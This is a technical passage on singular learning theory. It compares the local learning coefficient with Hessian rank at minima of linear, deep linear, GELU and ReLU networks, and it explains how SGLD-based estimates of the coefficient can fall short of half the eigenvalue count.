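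We can divide UV into four blocks, according to whether an entry belongs to the first q outputs and whether it belongs to the first q inputs. Three of the blocks involve the first q outputs, the first q inputs, or both, and together they have q(M + N − q) entries. These entries vary independently at first order, so we can use them as coordinates, and K is quadratic in them. The Hessian rank is also q(M + N − q), as the formula gives when both ranks are q.

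When these three blocks match the target, the fourth block is a product PQ. P has M − q rows and k columns and contains the output weights of the spare units, with a small correction for the units in use. Q has k rows and N − q columns and contains their input weights, corrected in the same way. Both are zero at the minimum. K therefore behaves like

|u|² + ‖PQ‖²,

where u has q(M + N − q) coordinates. The second term is the residual function of the splitting lemma, up to constant factors. It is of fourth order, so the Hessian misses it entirely.

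### Three minima of a network with 26 parameters

Muta and Imaizumi consider a network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. The target copies the first input to the first output, so q = 1. One hidden unit does the copying and the other is spare. They compare three minima that differ only in the weights of the spare unit.

| Weights of the spare unit | rank U | rank V | r | r/2 | λ | Upper bound from the rank |
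|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs zero, one output weight 1 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Outputs zero, one input weight 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 21/2 | 21/2 | 47/4 |
| All zero | 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 19/2 |

When all the spare weights are zero, P is a column of nine numbers and Q is a row of two, so ‖PQ‖² = |P|²|Q|². The exponent of |P|² is 9/2 and that of |Q|² is 1. As with products of single weights, the smaller exponent determines λ for the product, so the spare unit adds 1 to the 6 from the quadratic part.

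If the spare unit keeps an output weight, P is nonzero and K is quadratic in the two entries of Q, which raises the rank from 12 to 14. If the spare unit keeps an input weight instead, K is quadratic in the nine entries of P, and the rank is 21. Both minima are Morse–Bott. λ is smaller when the inputs are cut because cutting the spare unit off from two inputs takes fewer conditions than cutting it off from nine outputs.

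Setting the remaining output weight to zero lowers the Hessian rank from 14 to 12 but leaves λ at 7. Half the rank is then 6, so using it in place of λ at the all-zero minimum would overstate the evidence by a factor of n, or a million with a million data points.

Muta and Imaizumi computed the Hessians numerically from the population loss, so sampling noise did not affect them, and found that the ranks did not exceed the bound 2λ. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions. We add zeros to the singular values of U and V to make M values u and N values v. For independent inputs with variance one, the Hessian then has an eigenvalue 2(u² + v²) for each pair of u and v, and any remaining eigenvalues are zero. At the three minima every singular value is 0 or 1, so each eigenvalue is 0, 2 or 4, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones.

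Nonzero eigenvalues are harder to count near the all-zero minimum. If the spare unit has an output weight of 0.01 and input weights of zero, two of the eigenvalues are 0.0002. Treating them as zero gives a rank of 12 instead of 14, but λ is still 7. If the unit instead has an input weight of 0.01 and output weights of zero, nine eigenvalues are this small and λ is 21/2. Equally small changes to the all-zero minimum can therefore leave λ at 7 or raise it to 21/2.

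Muta and Imaizumi also substitute these coefficients into their bound on the gap between true and training error. The bound's first term grows as √λ, so if the other constants are equal, it is about 1.22 times as large when the spare unit keeps an input weight as when it keeps an output weight.

### What the whole number j counts

With more than one spare unit, ‖PQ‖² no longer factors into |P|²|Q|². Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for every combination of sizes and ranks in 2005. In the form that Muta and Imaizumi use, for a minimum where the spare weights are all zero,

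λ = ½[q(M + N − q) + min over j of {j(M − q) + (N − q − j)(k − j)}],

where j runs over the whole numbers from 0 to k, and k is at most N − q. The number j is the rank of Q. It counts the independent directions in the spare hidden units that still receive a signal from the inputs.

The expression in braces counts the conditions for PQ to be zero when Q has rank j. Lowering the rank of Q to j takes (N − q − j)(k − j) conditions. P must then send the j-dimensional image of Q to zero in all M − q remaining outputs, which takes another j(M − q). Adding the q(M + N − q) conditions from the quadratic part gives the codimension of one piece of the zero set. Since λ is at most half the codimension of any piece that passes through the minimum, every j gives an upper bound on λ.

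The volume law shows that λ is no smaller than the best of these bounds. Let σ1 ≥ … ≥ σk be the singular values of Q. The condition ‖PQ‖² < ε confines each row of P to a width of about √ε/σi in the i-th direction, or to the width of the neighbourhood if that is smaller. Halving σi doubles this width in each of the M − q rows, so the volume available to P grows by a factor of 2^(M−q). Meanwhile, the volume of matrices Q with such singular values shrinks by a factor of 2^(N−q+k+1−2i), by the standard formula for the density of singular values. If the gain exceeds the loss, it pays to shrink σi all the way to √ε, where it stops restricting P. Otherwise, it pays to leave σi at a size that does not depend on ε. So σi adds to 2λ the smaller of

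M − q and N − q + k + 1 − 2i.

The second number falls by 2 from each singular value to the next, so the largest j singular values keep their size while the rest shrink. Adding up the contributions gives the expression in braces. If the two numbers are equal for some i, all sizes of σi between √ε and 1 contribute equally, which produces a logarithm and makes m = 2. This happens, for example, with the product of two single weights.

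Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives the coefficient of the whole model, which is the smallest local coefficient λ on the zero set. Muta and Imaizumi apply it to the origin by noting that multiplying P and Q by t multiplies ‖PQ‖² by t⁴. As in the tanh network with a zero target, this rescaling shows that no other minimum of ‖PQ‖² has a smaller λ than the origin, so the formula gives λ there. Kurumadani recovers the formula in a special case from the derivatives of the log-likelihood ratio at points where the zero set is smooth.

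### A square network with a zero target

If a network has four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, and the target is zero, then q = 0, k = 4 and d = 32. At the origin, where all the weights are zero, the possible values of j give the following counts.

| j = rank V | Conditions on U, 4j | Conditions on V, (4 − j)² | Total | Half the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 13/2 |
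| 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 13/2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The smallest total is 12, so λ = 6. The Hessian rank is 0, which by itself implies only that λ lies between 0 and 8. The calculation with singular values gives the same total. The four numbers N − q + k + 1 − 2i are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and M − q is 4, so the contributions are 4, 4, 3 and 1. Two singular values keep their size and two shrink, so most of the low-loss volume near the origin lies near matrices V of rank 2.

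Near a minimum where V = 0 and U is invertible, UV is zero only if V is zero. K is then quadratic in the 16 entries of V and does not depend on U along the zero set. The Hessian has rank 16, so λ is 8. With a million data points, λ log n is 110.5 at this minimum and 82.9 at the origin. The difference corresponds to a factor of n², or a trillion, in the evidence.

For minima between these two, we need the splitting for general ranks. Repeating the block calculation shows that K always behaves like r squares plus ‖PQ‖². P now has M − rank U rows and Q has N − rank V columns. The number k of hidden directions between them is

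k = h + q − rank U − rank V.

The minimum is Morse–Bott exactly when P or Q has no entries, which means that k = 0, U has rank M or V has rank N. With V = 0, the square network has these values:

| rank U | r | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 13/2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Each increase of 1 in the rank of U adds 4 to the Hessian rank. The first two increases don't change λ, because some nearby matrices V of rank 2 still give zero output. When U has rank 3, a nearby V must have rank at most 1 to keep the output zero, so the codimension-12 piece of the zero set no longer contains the minimum.

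In a slightly larger network, one minimum can have a lower Hessian rank but a larger λ than another minimum for the same function. Suppose each layer has six units and the target is still zero. If U and V both have rank 3, then k = 0, the Hessian rank is 27 and λ is 27/2. If V = 0 and U has rank 4, the Hessian rank is 24. P is then 2 × 2 and Q is 2 × 6, and their product adds 2 to half the Hessian rank, so λ is 14.

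### When nobody knows the target's rank

In the network with four units per layer, targets of rank 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have coefficients of 6, 7, 15/2, 8 and 8 at minima where all the spare weights are zero. Half the Hessian rank at the same minima is 0, 7/2, 6, 15/2 and 8. The gap shrinks as the target's rank rises, and reaches zero at rank 4, where there are no spare hidden units. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) gives λ = 6 for another case without spare units, with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a target of rank 3. The Hessian rank is 12, so half of it is also 6, while half the parameter count is 21/2.

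Statisticians often fit this model to find the rank of the target, but calculating the penalty λ log n requires already knowing that rank. Drton and Plummer (2013) point out this circularity in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. Plugging in an estimated rank doesn't solve the problem, because λ jumps when the target changes slightly. For example, adding a tiny multiple of the identity to a zero target raises λ from 6 to 8 in the square network. Drton and Plummer instead average the approximations for the possible ranks, with weights that depend on the data.

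### More than two layers

Aoyagi solved the case of any number of layers in 2024 and restated the formula in a later paper on ReLU networks. The target again contributes q(M + N − q)/2 to λ. The other part depends on the numbers of spare units in the narrowest layers, counting the inputs and outputs as layers. If some layer has exactly q units, this part is zero and λ = q(M + N − q)/2 at any depth. The Hessian rank is then q(M + N − q) at every minimum, so all the minima are Morse–Bott. Adding biases to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs. Together, the biases shift the output by one vector, and K is quadratic in that shift, so half the Hessian rank rises by the same amount.

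The formula is complicated, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, show that it always equals half the codimension of the largest piece of the zero set. They also show that this codimension doesn't depend on the order of the layer widths. For a zero target and four units in every layer, their formula gives these values at the origin:

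| Layers of weights | d | r/2 | λ | Upper bound from the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 | 0 | 11/2 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0 | 5 | 400 |

Depth lowers λ because the reduction of the signal to zero can be split across layers. Two layers require the fewest conditions when each removes two of the four dimensions, which takes 4 conditions on the first layer and 8 on the second. With four layers, each can remove one dimension, which takes 1, 2, 3 and 4 conditions, or 10 in total. Any further layers have no dimensions left to remove, so λ stays at 5.

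Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's translation of Aoyagi's formula for the multiplicity m mistakenly omits the 1 added at the end. Without that 1, m would be 0 at the origin of the two-layer network, but m is always at least 1.

Before the general formula for λ was available, *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) derived the range and rank deficiency of the Hessian for deep linear networks and presented the rank as a measure of the effective number of parameters. At the origin with a zero target, the rank is zero for any network with at least two layers, while 2λ is at least 10 in the networks with four units per layer.

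The local learning coefficient equals half the Hessian rank at other minima of deep networks, including three that Muta and Imaizumi examine. Their network has five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output, which gives 23 parameters. Its target is zero. At each of the three minima, one of the three weight matrices is zero and the other two have full rank.

| Zero matrix | r | λ |
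|---|---|---|
| Last | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 3/2 |
| First | 5 | 5/2 |

In each case K behaves like a sum of squares, one for each unit or input that feeds into the zero matrix. Muta and Imaizumi give λ = 1/2 for the minimum where the last matrix is zero. This must be a slip, because their formula, half the number of outputs times the number of units in the last hidden layer, gives 1. The Hessian rank r also rules out 1/2, since r is 2 there and λ can't be less than r/2. If all three matrices are zero, r drops to 0 but λ is still 1.

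Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's theorem gives the smallest λ on the zero set. They expect λ to equal half the local codimension at every minimum, but leave the proof to later work. For two layers, the splitting into squares and ‖PQ‖² already proves this. For deeper networks, *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives λ at any minimum in terms of the ranks of the matrices and their products. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the formula to generate test cases with different coefficients within one network, whereas Lau and colleagues had checked their estimates against Aoyagi's values on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

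Hitchcock and Hoogland caution that linear networks have only a limited range of degeneracy. In these networks, λ can exceed half the Hessian rank, but it never falls below half the codimension of the largest nearby piece of the zero set. λ does fall below that value in the tanh network with two hidden units and a zero target. Every piece of the zero set through the origin has codimension 2, so half the codimension is 1, but λ is 2/3.

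## What happens when both numbers are measured on a network

For most nonlinear networks, nobody knows λ exactly, and the computed Hessian of a trained network rarely has eigenvalues of exactly zero. Researchers therefore estimate λ by random sampling and replace the rank with a count of the eigenvalues above some cut-off. Although λ is at least half the rank at a minimum of the population loss, an estimate of λ can easily be less than half the eigenvalue count, because the estimate and the count both depend on the amount of data and on settings the researchers choose.

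### Estimating λ by sampling

Lau and colleagues draw parameters at random from the neighbourhood of w*, favouring those with low loss, and compute

λ̂ = nβ(mean sampled loss − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n.

Both losses are averages over the n data points. The sampling density is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) times a factor that keeps the samples close to w*.

If we ignore sampling noise and write t for nβ, the density is proportional to exp(−tK). When m = 1, the integral of exp(−tK) is proportional to t^(−λ), for the same reason that the evidence is proportional to n^(−λ). The mean of K is minus the derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to t, which is λ/t. The estimate is t times this mean, which is λ. For K = w², the samples have variance 1/(2t), so the mean of K is 1/(2t) and the estimate is 1/2. For K = w⁴, the mean is 1/(4t) and the estimate is 1/4.

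The samples typically have loss gaps of order 1/t, so λ̂ describes the shape of the loss at that tolerance. With n = 100,000 data points, log n is 11.5, so t = n/log n is about 8,700 and the tolerance is about 0.0001. The true λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

Choosing β = 1/log n limits the bias that noise in the data causes in λ̂. Suppose the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the model is regular with d parameters, and w* reproduces the true distribution. The sample loss is lowest at a point slightly away from w*, and L_n(w*) exceeds that lowest value by d/(2n) on average. This lowers λ̂ by βd/2. With β = 1, this would cancel all of λ = d/2. With β = 1/log n, it removes a fraction 1/log n, which is 8.7% at 100,000 data points and 4.8% at a billion. So even for a quadratic loss with a full-rank Hessian, the average estimate at w* is a little below half the rank.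 Watanabe proved that the bias vanishes as n grows.

Drawing the samples exactly is too slow for large networks, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the parameters by

Δw = −(h/2)[tG + γ(w − w*)] + noise.

Here h is the step size, G is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, and the noise has variance h in each coordinate. The γ term pulls the parameters back towards w*. They discard an initial stretch, known as the burn-in, and average the loss over the remaining steps. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimate still converges to λ with the γ term, under suitable conditions on γ.

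### Why an estimate can fall below half the rank

Suppose a regression model predicts √δ·wx1 + w²x2 from two independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, where δ is a small positive number and the best prediction is zero. Then

K = δw² + w⁴.

For K(w) = δw² + w⁴ with δ > 0, the second derivative at zero is 2δ, so the Hessian rank r is 1 and λ = r/2 = 1/2, however small δ is. The two terms are equal at w = √δ, where K = 2δ². At loss gaps well above δ², the quartic term dominates and K is approximately w⁴, which has λ = 1/4.

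The ideal estimate, with perfect sampling and no noise in the data, follows from a change of scale. Setting w = t^(−1/4)x gives

tK = ax² + x⁴, where a = δ√t.

The density of x is proportional to exp(−ax² − x⁴). Integrating by parts shows that the mean of x(2ax + 4x³) is exactly 1. The mean of x⁴ is therefore 1/4 minus a/2 times the mean of x², and

λ̂ = 1/4 + (a/2) × (mean of x²).

For δ = 0.001 and n = 100,000, a is 0.093 and the mean of x² is 0.326, so λ̂ is about 0.27. With a thousand such directions, half the Hessian rank would be 500 and the estimate would be about 265.

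| n | Tolerance 1/t | a | Ideal λ̂ | r/2 and λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 7 × 10^(−3) | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10⁵ | 1 × 10^(−4) | 0.093 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 10⁶ | 1 × 10^(−5) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 10⁷ | 2 × 10^(−6) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 10⁸ | 2 × 10^(−7) | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 10⁹ | 2 × 10^(−8) | 6.9 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The estimate passes 3/8, halfway between the quartic and quadratic values, at about 20 million data points. Since the estimate depends on δ and t only through δ√t, making δ ten times smaller moves the whole transition to slightly more than a hundred times as much data.

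A logarithm in the volume law lowers λ̂ just as it lowers the apparent exponent, even if K has no small coefficients. For K = a²b² at the origin, where λ is 1/2, the ideal estimate is about 0.41 with 100,000 data points. This estimate still satisfies the inequality, because half the rank is 0 there. Violations are most likely at Morse–Bott minima, where λ equals r/2 and any underestimate puts λ̂ below half the rank.

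### Where to cut off the eigenvalues

The choice of cut-off can make the same estimate appear to violate the inequality or satisfy it. In the example with δ = 0.001, the eigenvalue is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.27. A cut-off of 0.001 includes the eigenvalue, so half the count is 1/2 and the estimate is below it. A cut-off of 0.01 excludes the eigenvalue, so half the count is 0 and the estimate is above it.

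The sampler has a cut-off of its own. Take a direction in which K = ½μv², with eigenvalue μ. The density of v is then proportional to exp(−½(tμ + γ)v²), so v has variance 1/(tμ + γ), and the direction adds

½ · μ/(μ + γ/t)

to λ̂. Summing over directions shows that, for a purely quadratic loss, 2λ̂ is exactly MacKay's effective dimension with γ/t as its cut-off α. An eigenvalue of γ/t counts as half a direction. With γ = 1 and 100,000 data points, this soft cut-off is about 0.0001.

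Counting the Hessian's eigenvalues above the same cut-off works if K is purely quadratic, but not if K = δw² + w⁴. In that case, the quartic term keeps w so small that the quadratic term has little effect until δ√t is about 1, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.02. To match λ̂, the cut-off would therefore have to be about 200 times higher for this direction than for a purely quadratic one, so no single cut-off is right for a network that has both kinds of direction.

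Finite data also shift eigenvalues that should be zero away from zero. Suppose a network's output is abx, the labels are pure noise with variance one, and x has variance one. At the origin, the population Hessian is zero, but the Hessian of the sample loss has off-diagonal entries of −2s, where s is the average of x times the label. With n data points, s is typically of size 1/√n. The eigenvalues are 2s and −2s, or about ±0.006 with 100,000 data points. So the origin is a minimum of the population loss but a saddle point of the sample loss, and counting eigenvalues above 0.001 in absolute value would give a half-rank of 1 instead of 0.

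Small eigenvalues aren't always noise, though. In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) study networks that learn to imitate another network, and compute the Hessian where the two networks' weights match. With polynomial activation functions, they interpret its rank as an effective number of parameters. With the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, they found full rank in every numerical case. A full-rank Hessian at such a minimum means λ is d/2 however small the eigenvalues are, but λ̂ would be lower at any n for which many of them are below the sampler's cut-off. Couto and colleagues also show that the smaller eigenvalues govern how learning proceeds at late times. Gradient descent moves slowest in the corresponding directions, so setting these eigenvalues to zero would discard what takes longest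 to learn.

### GELU and ReLU networks that output zero

Muta and Imaizumi compared the two measurements on three small nonlinear networks, each with three inputs, one output and a target of zero. The first network has one hidden layer of 5 units, the second has one hidden layer of 10, and the third has five hidden layers of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 units. Without biases, they have 20, 40 and 120 weights. They tested each network with GELU and with ReLU activations.

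They built five minima by hand in each network instead of training it. At the i-th minimum, the first i − 1 units of the last hidden layer have zero input weights and the other units have zero output weights, so no unit in that layer contributes to the output. All remaining weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution.

For each minimum, they drew 1,024 inputs from a standard normal distribution and computed the Hessian's eigenvalues. They then ran SGLD for 2,500 steps of size 0.0003 with γ = 1 and discarded the first 750 steps. Every step used all 1,024 inputs, so there was no batch noise. The labels had no noise, and the loss at w* was exactly zero, so the sampler could not reach a lower loss.

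In the GELU networks, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. Muta and Imaizumi could not determine the exact ranks, because the eigenvalues decrease gradually towards zero.

This is weaker support for the theorem than it may seem. With 1,024 inputs, t is about 148, so the sampler's soft cut-off γ/t is about 0.007. In directions where K is nearly quadratic, 2λ̂ is a smoothed count of the eigenvalues above that level, so it would roughly match the number of large eigenvalues even if the theorem were false for the small ones.

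The chain was also too short for the flattest directions. It starts at w*, and after s steps the variance in a direction with eigenvalue μ reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−hs(tμ + γ)) of its final value. For μ = 0, this is only 53% after 2,500 steps. Each quadratic direction would add 1/2 to the true λ, but averaged over the retained steps, it adds about 0.45 to λ̂ if its eigenvalue is 0.07, about 0.15 if it is 0.007, and about 0.02 if it is 0.0007.

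Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ̂ to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero. But the rank bound applies to λ, and λ̂ can be too low. In the example δw² + w⁴ with 100,000 data points, 2λ̂ is 0.53 although the rank is 1, so rounding down would discard a nonzero eigenvalue.

The local learning coefficient λ is hard to calculate for general networks, so it was estimated. But for the first three minima of the one-layer GELU networks, the methods used for tanh give its exact value. Let p be the number of hidden units.

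Both minima are Morse–Bott. At the first, all the output weights are zero and K is quadratic in them, so r = p. At the second, K is quadratic in the p − 1 zero output weights and in the three input weights of the remaining unit, so r = p + 2.

At the third minimum, two units have zero input weights. To first order, their contribution to the output depends only on the sum of their input weights, each multiplied by its unit's output weight. This sum has three components, so r = (p − 2) + 3 = p + 1. Keeping the sum at zero leaves three directions in which the input weights can still move. Near zero, GELU(z) is z/2 + z²/√(2π) + …, and the squared terms of the two units don't cancel unless their output weights add up to zero. K therefore grows as the fourth power of distance in these three directions, which adds 3/4 to λ.

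| Minimum | r/2, 5 units | λ, 5 units | r/2, 10 units | λ, 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7/2 | 7/2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 15/4 | 11/2 | 25/4 |

The third minimum has a lower rank than the second but a higher λ. These values could be used to check λ̂ in a nonlinear network.

The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU networks, and the results there did not clearly support it. At the second to fifth minima of the one-layer networks, the Hessian doesn't even exist. ReLU has a kink at zero, and a unit with zero input weights is at the kink for every input. K then contains terms proportional to the length of that unit's input weight vector times another unit's output weight, and these terms have no second derivatives at zero. The computed eigenvalues therefore depend on the slope that the software assigns to the kink. That slope is usually zero, so the computed Hessian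 misses directions in which K rises quadratically.

At the first minimum, by contrast, all units have nonzero input weights, and averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out the kinks, so the population loss has a well-defined Hessian. K is quadratic in the output weights, and λ = r/2 = p/2, as for GELU. Any mismatch between λ and r/2 at that minimum of a one-layer network would have to come from the measurements.

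### How accurate the estimates are where λ is known

Linear networks allow a larger test because their exact coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random linear networks in each of six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. Networks in the smallest class had two to five hidden layers of 5 to 50 units, and those in the largest had up to 40 hidden layers of 500 to 3,000 units. They used 100,000 or a million data points and ran SGLD for 10,000 or 50,000 steps, keeping only the last tenth of the steps.

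The estimates followed the theoretical values across all six classes, both at the known solution and at solutions that ordinary training had found from the same data. Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings once for each size class, and some chains diverged.

The theoretical values in this test are the smallest λ at any minimum for the given target, while the estimates come from randomly generated minima. As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, this smallest value is a lower bound on λ at each of those minima. For example, in the linear network with four inputs, four hidden units, four outputs and a zero target, λ is 6 at the origin and 8 at some other minima. An estimate of 6 at one of those other minima would match the theoretical value but be 25% too low.

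Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers at minima where they knew the exact λ. The networks had up to about 100 million parameters for the most degenerate minima and up to about 10,000 for more typical ones. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima but was accurate at the typical ones. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter, based on the RMSProp and Adam optimizers, gave less variable estimates but overestimated λ at typical minima. They also preserved the true order of the minima more often, which matters more for comparing minima than the size of the estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp variant because it works over a wider range of step sizes and its failures are easy to notice, since too large a step gives estimates orders of magnitude above d/2.

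No theorem explains why SGLD works on these networks. Existing proofs that it converges require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The loss gap w⁴ shows how the chain can diverge. Without noise, and ignoring γ, one step takes w to w − 2htw³. If |w| is above 1/√(ht), the step overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side, and each later step overshoots by more. With h = 10^(−5) and 100,000 data points, this happens beyond |w| = 3.4, while samples near the minimum typically stay within 0.1. The chain would eventually cross that threshold, but in practice a run ends long before it does.

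For nonlinear networks the evidence is indirect. Furman and Lau estimated λ for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using both SGLD and a slower sampler that uses the full gradient and corrects its numerical errors. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. This agreement doesn't show that either estimate matches the true λ, which nobody knows for that network, and both samplers would be subject to the same crossover at finite n.

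### Other reasons for a mismatch

If λ̂ is below half the eigenvalue count, w* may not be a minimum. The estimator subtracts the loss at w*, so if that loss exceeds the local minimum by 1/t, λ̂ drops by 1. With 100,000 data points, 1/t is about 0.0001. For example, if K = ½v² and training stopped at v = 0.01, the excess loss is only 0.00005, but it lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.07. At v = 0.02, the estimate would be −1.24.

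Lau and colleagues report that negative estimates occur when w* isn't close to a local minimum, or when the sampler moves into a region with lower loss. In a network with a large λ, a modest excess loss at w* also lowers the estimate but leaves it positive, so the error is easier to miss. Furman and Lau applied a modified version of λ̂ during training, as linear networks passed close to a series of saddle points. The estimate rose each time the loss fell, which made it a useful signal of change. The rank inequality doesn't apply there, because a saddle point isn't a minimum.

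If the step size is too small, λ̂ is too low because the samples don't have time to spread, while too large a step size makes it too high because numerical error spreads them too far. In a quadratic direction the long-run contribution is ½/(1 − htμ/4) when γ is negligible, so the direction adds 1 instead of 1/2 at htμ = 2, and the chain diverges at htμ = 4. Convergence within s steps requires htμ to be at least about 1/s, so a single step size can handle eigenvalues that differ by a factor of at most about 4s, or 10,000 for a chain of 2,500 steps. Eigenvalues in a network often differ by more than that, which is one reason to adapt the step size for each parameter. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss has stopped rising, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

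The γ term can also distort the result. With 1,024 data points and γ = 1, a quadratic direction with eigenvalue 0.5 adds 0.49 to λ̂. Raising γ to 100 lowers this to 0.21, because the samples then stay close to w* regardless of the loss. Lowering γ too far lets the samples drift to other minima. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when the sampling chains have problems.

All these problems would arise together in a large trained network, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report both an eigenvalue count and λ̂ for the same one. Lau and colleagues estimated λ̂ for ResNet18, an image classifier, as it trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, but they did not count eigenvalues. They found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ̂ and better test accuracy. Their chains had 2,500 or 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10^(−7). With 50,000 training images,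 such a chain comes close to convergence along a quadratic direction only if the eigenvalue is roughly 0.4 or more. Lau and colleagues compare these estimates only with each other, which is safer than comparing them with a count that includes much smaller eigenvalues.

A direct comparison would need eigenvalue counts at several cut-offs and λ̂ at several values of t. The chains would have to be long enough to explore the flattest directions that the count includes. If λ̂ starts below half the count and climbs towards it as t grows, the likely cause is a crossover like the one in δw² + w⁴. If λ̂ falls steadily as t grows and eventually turns negative, the network is probably not at a minimum.
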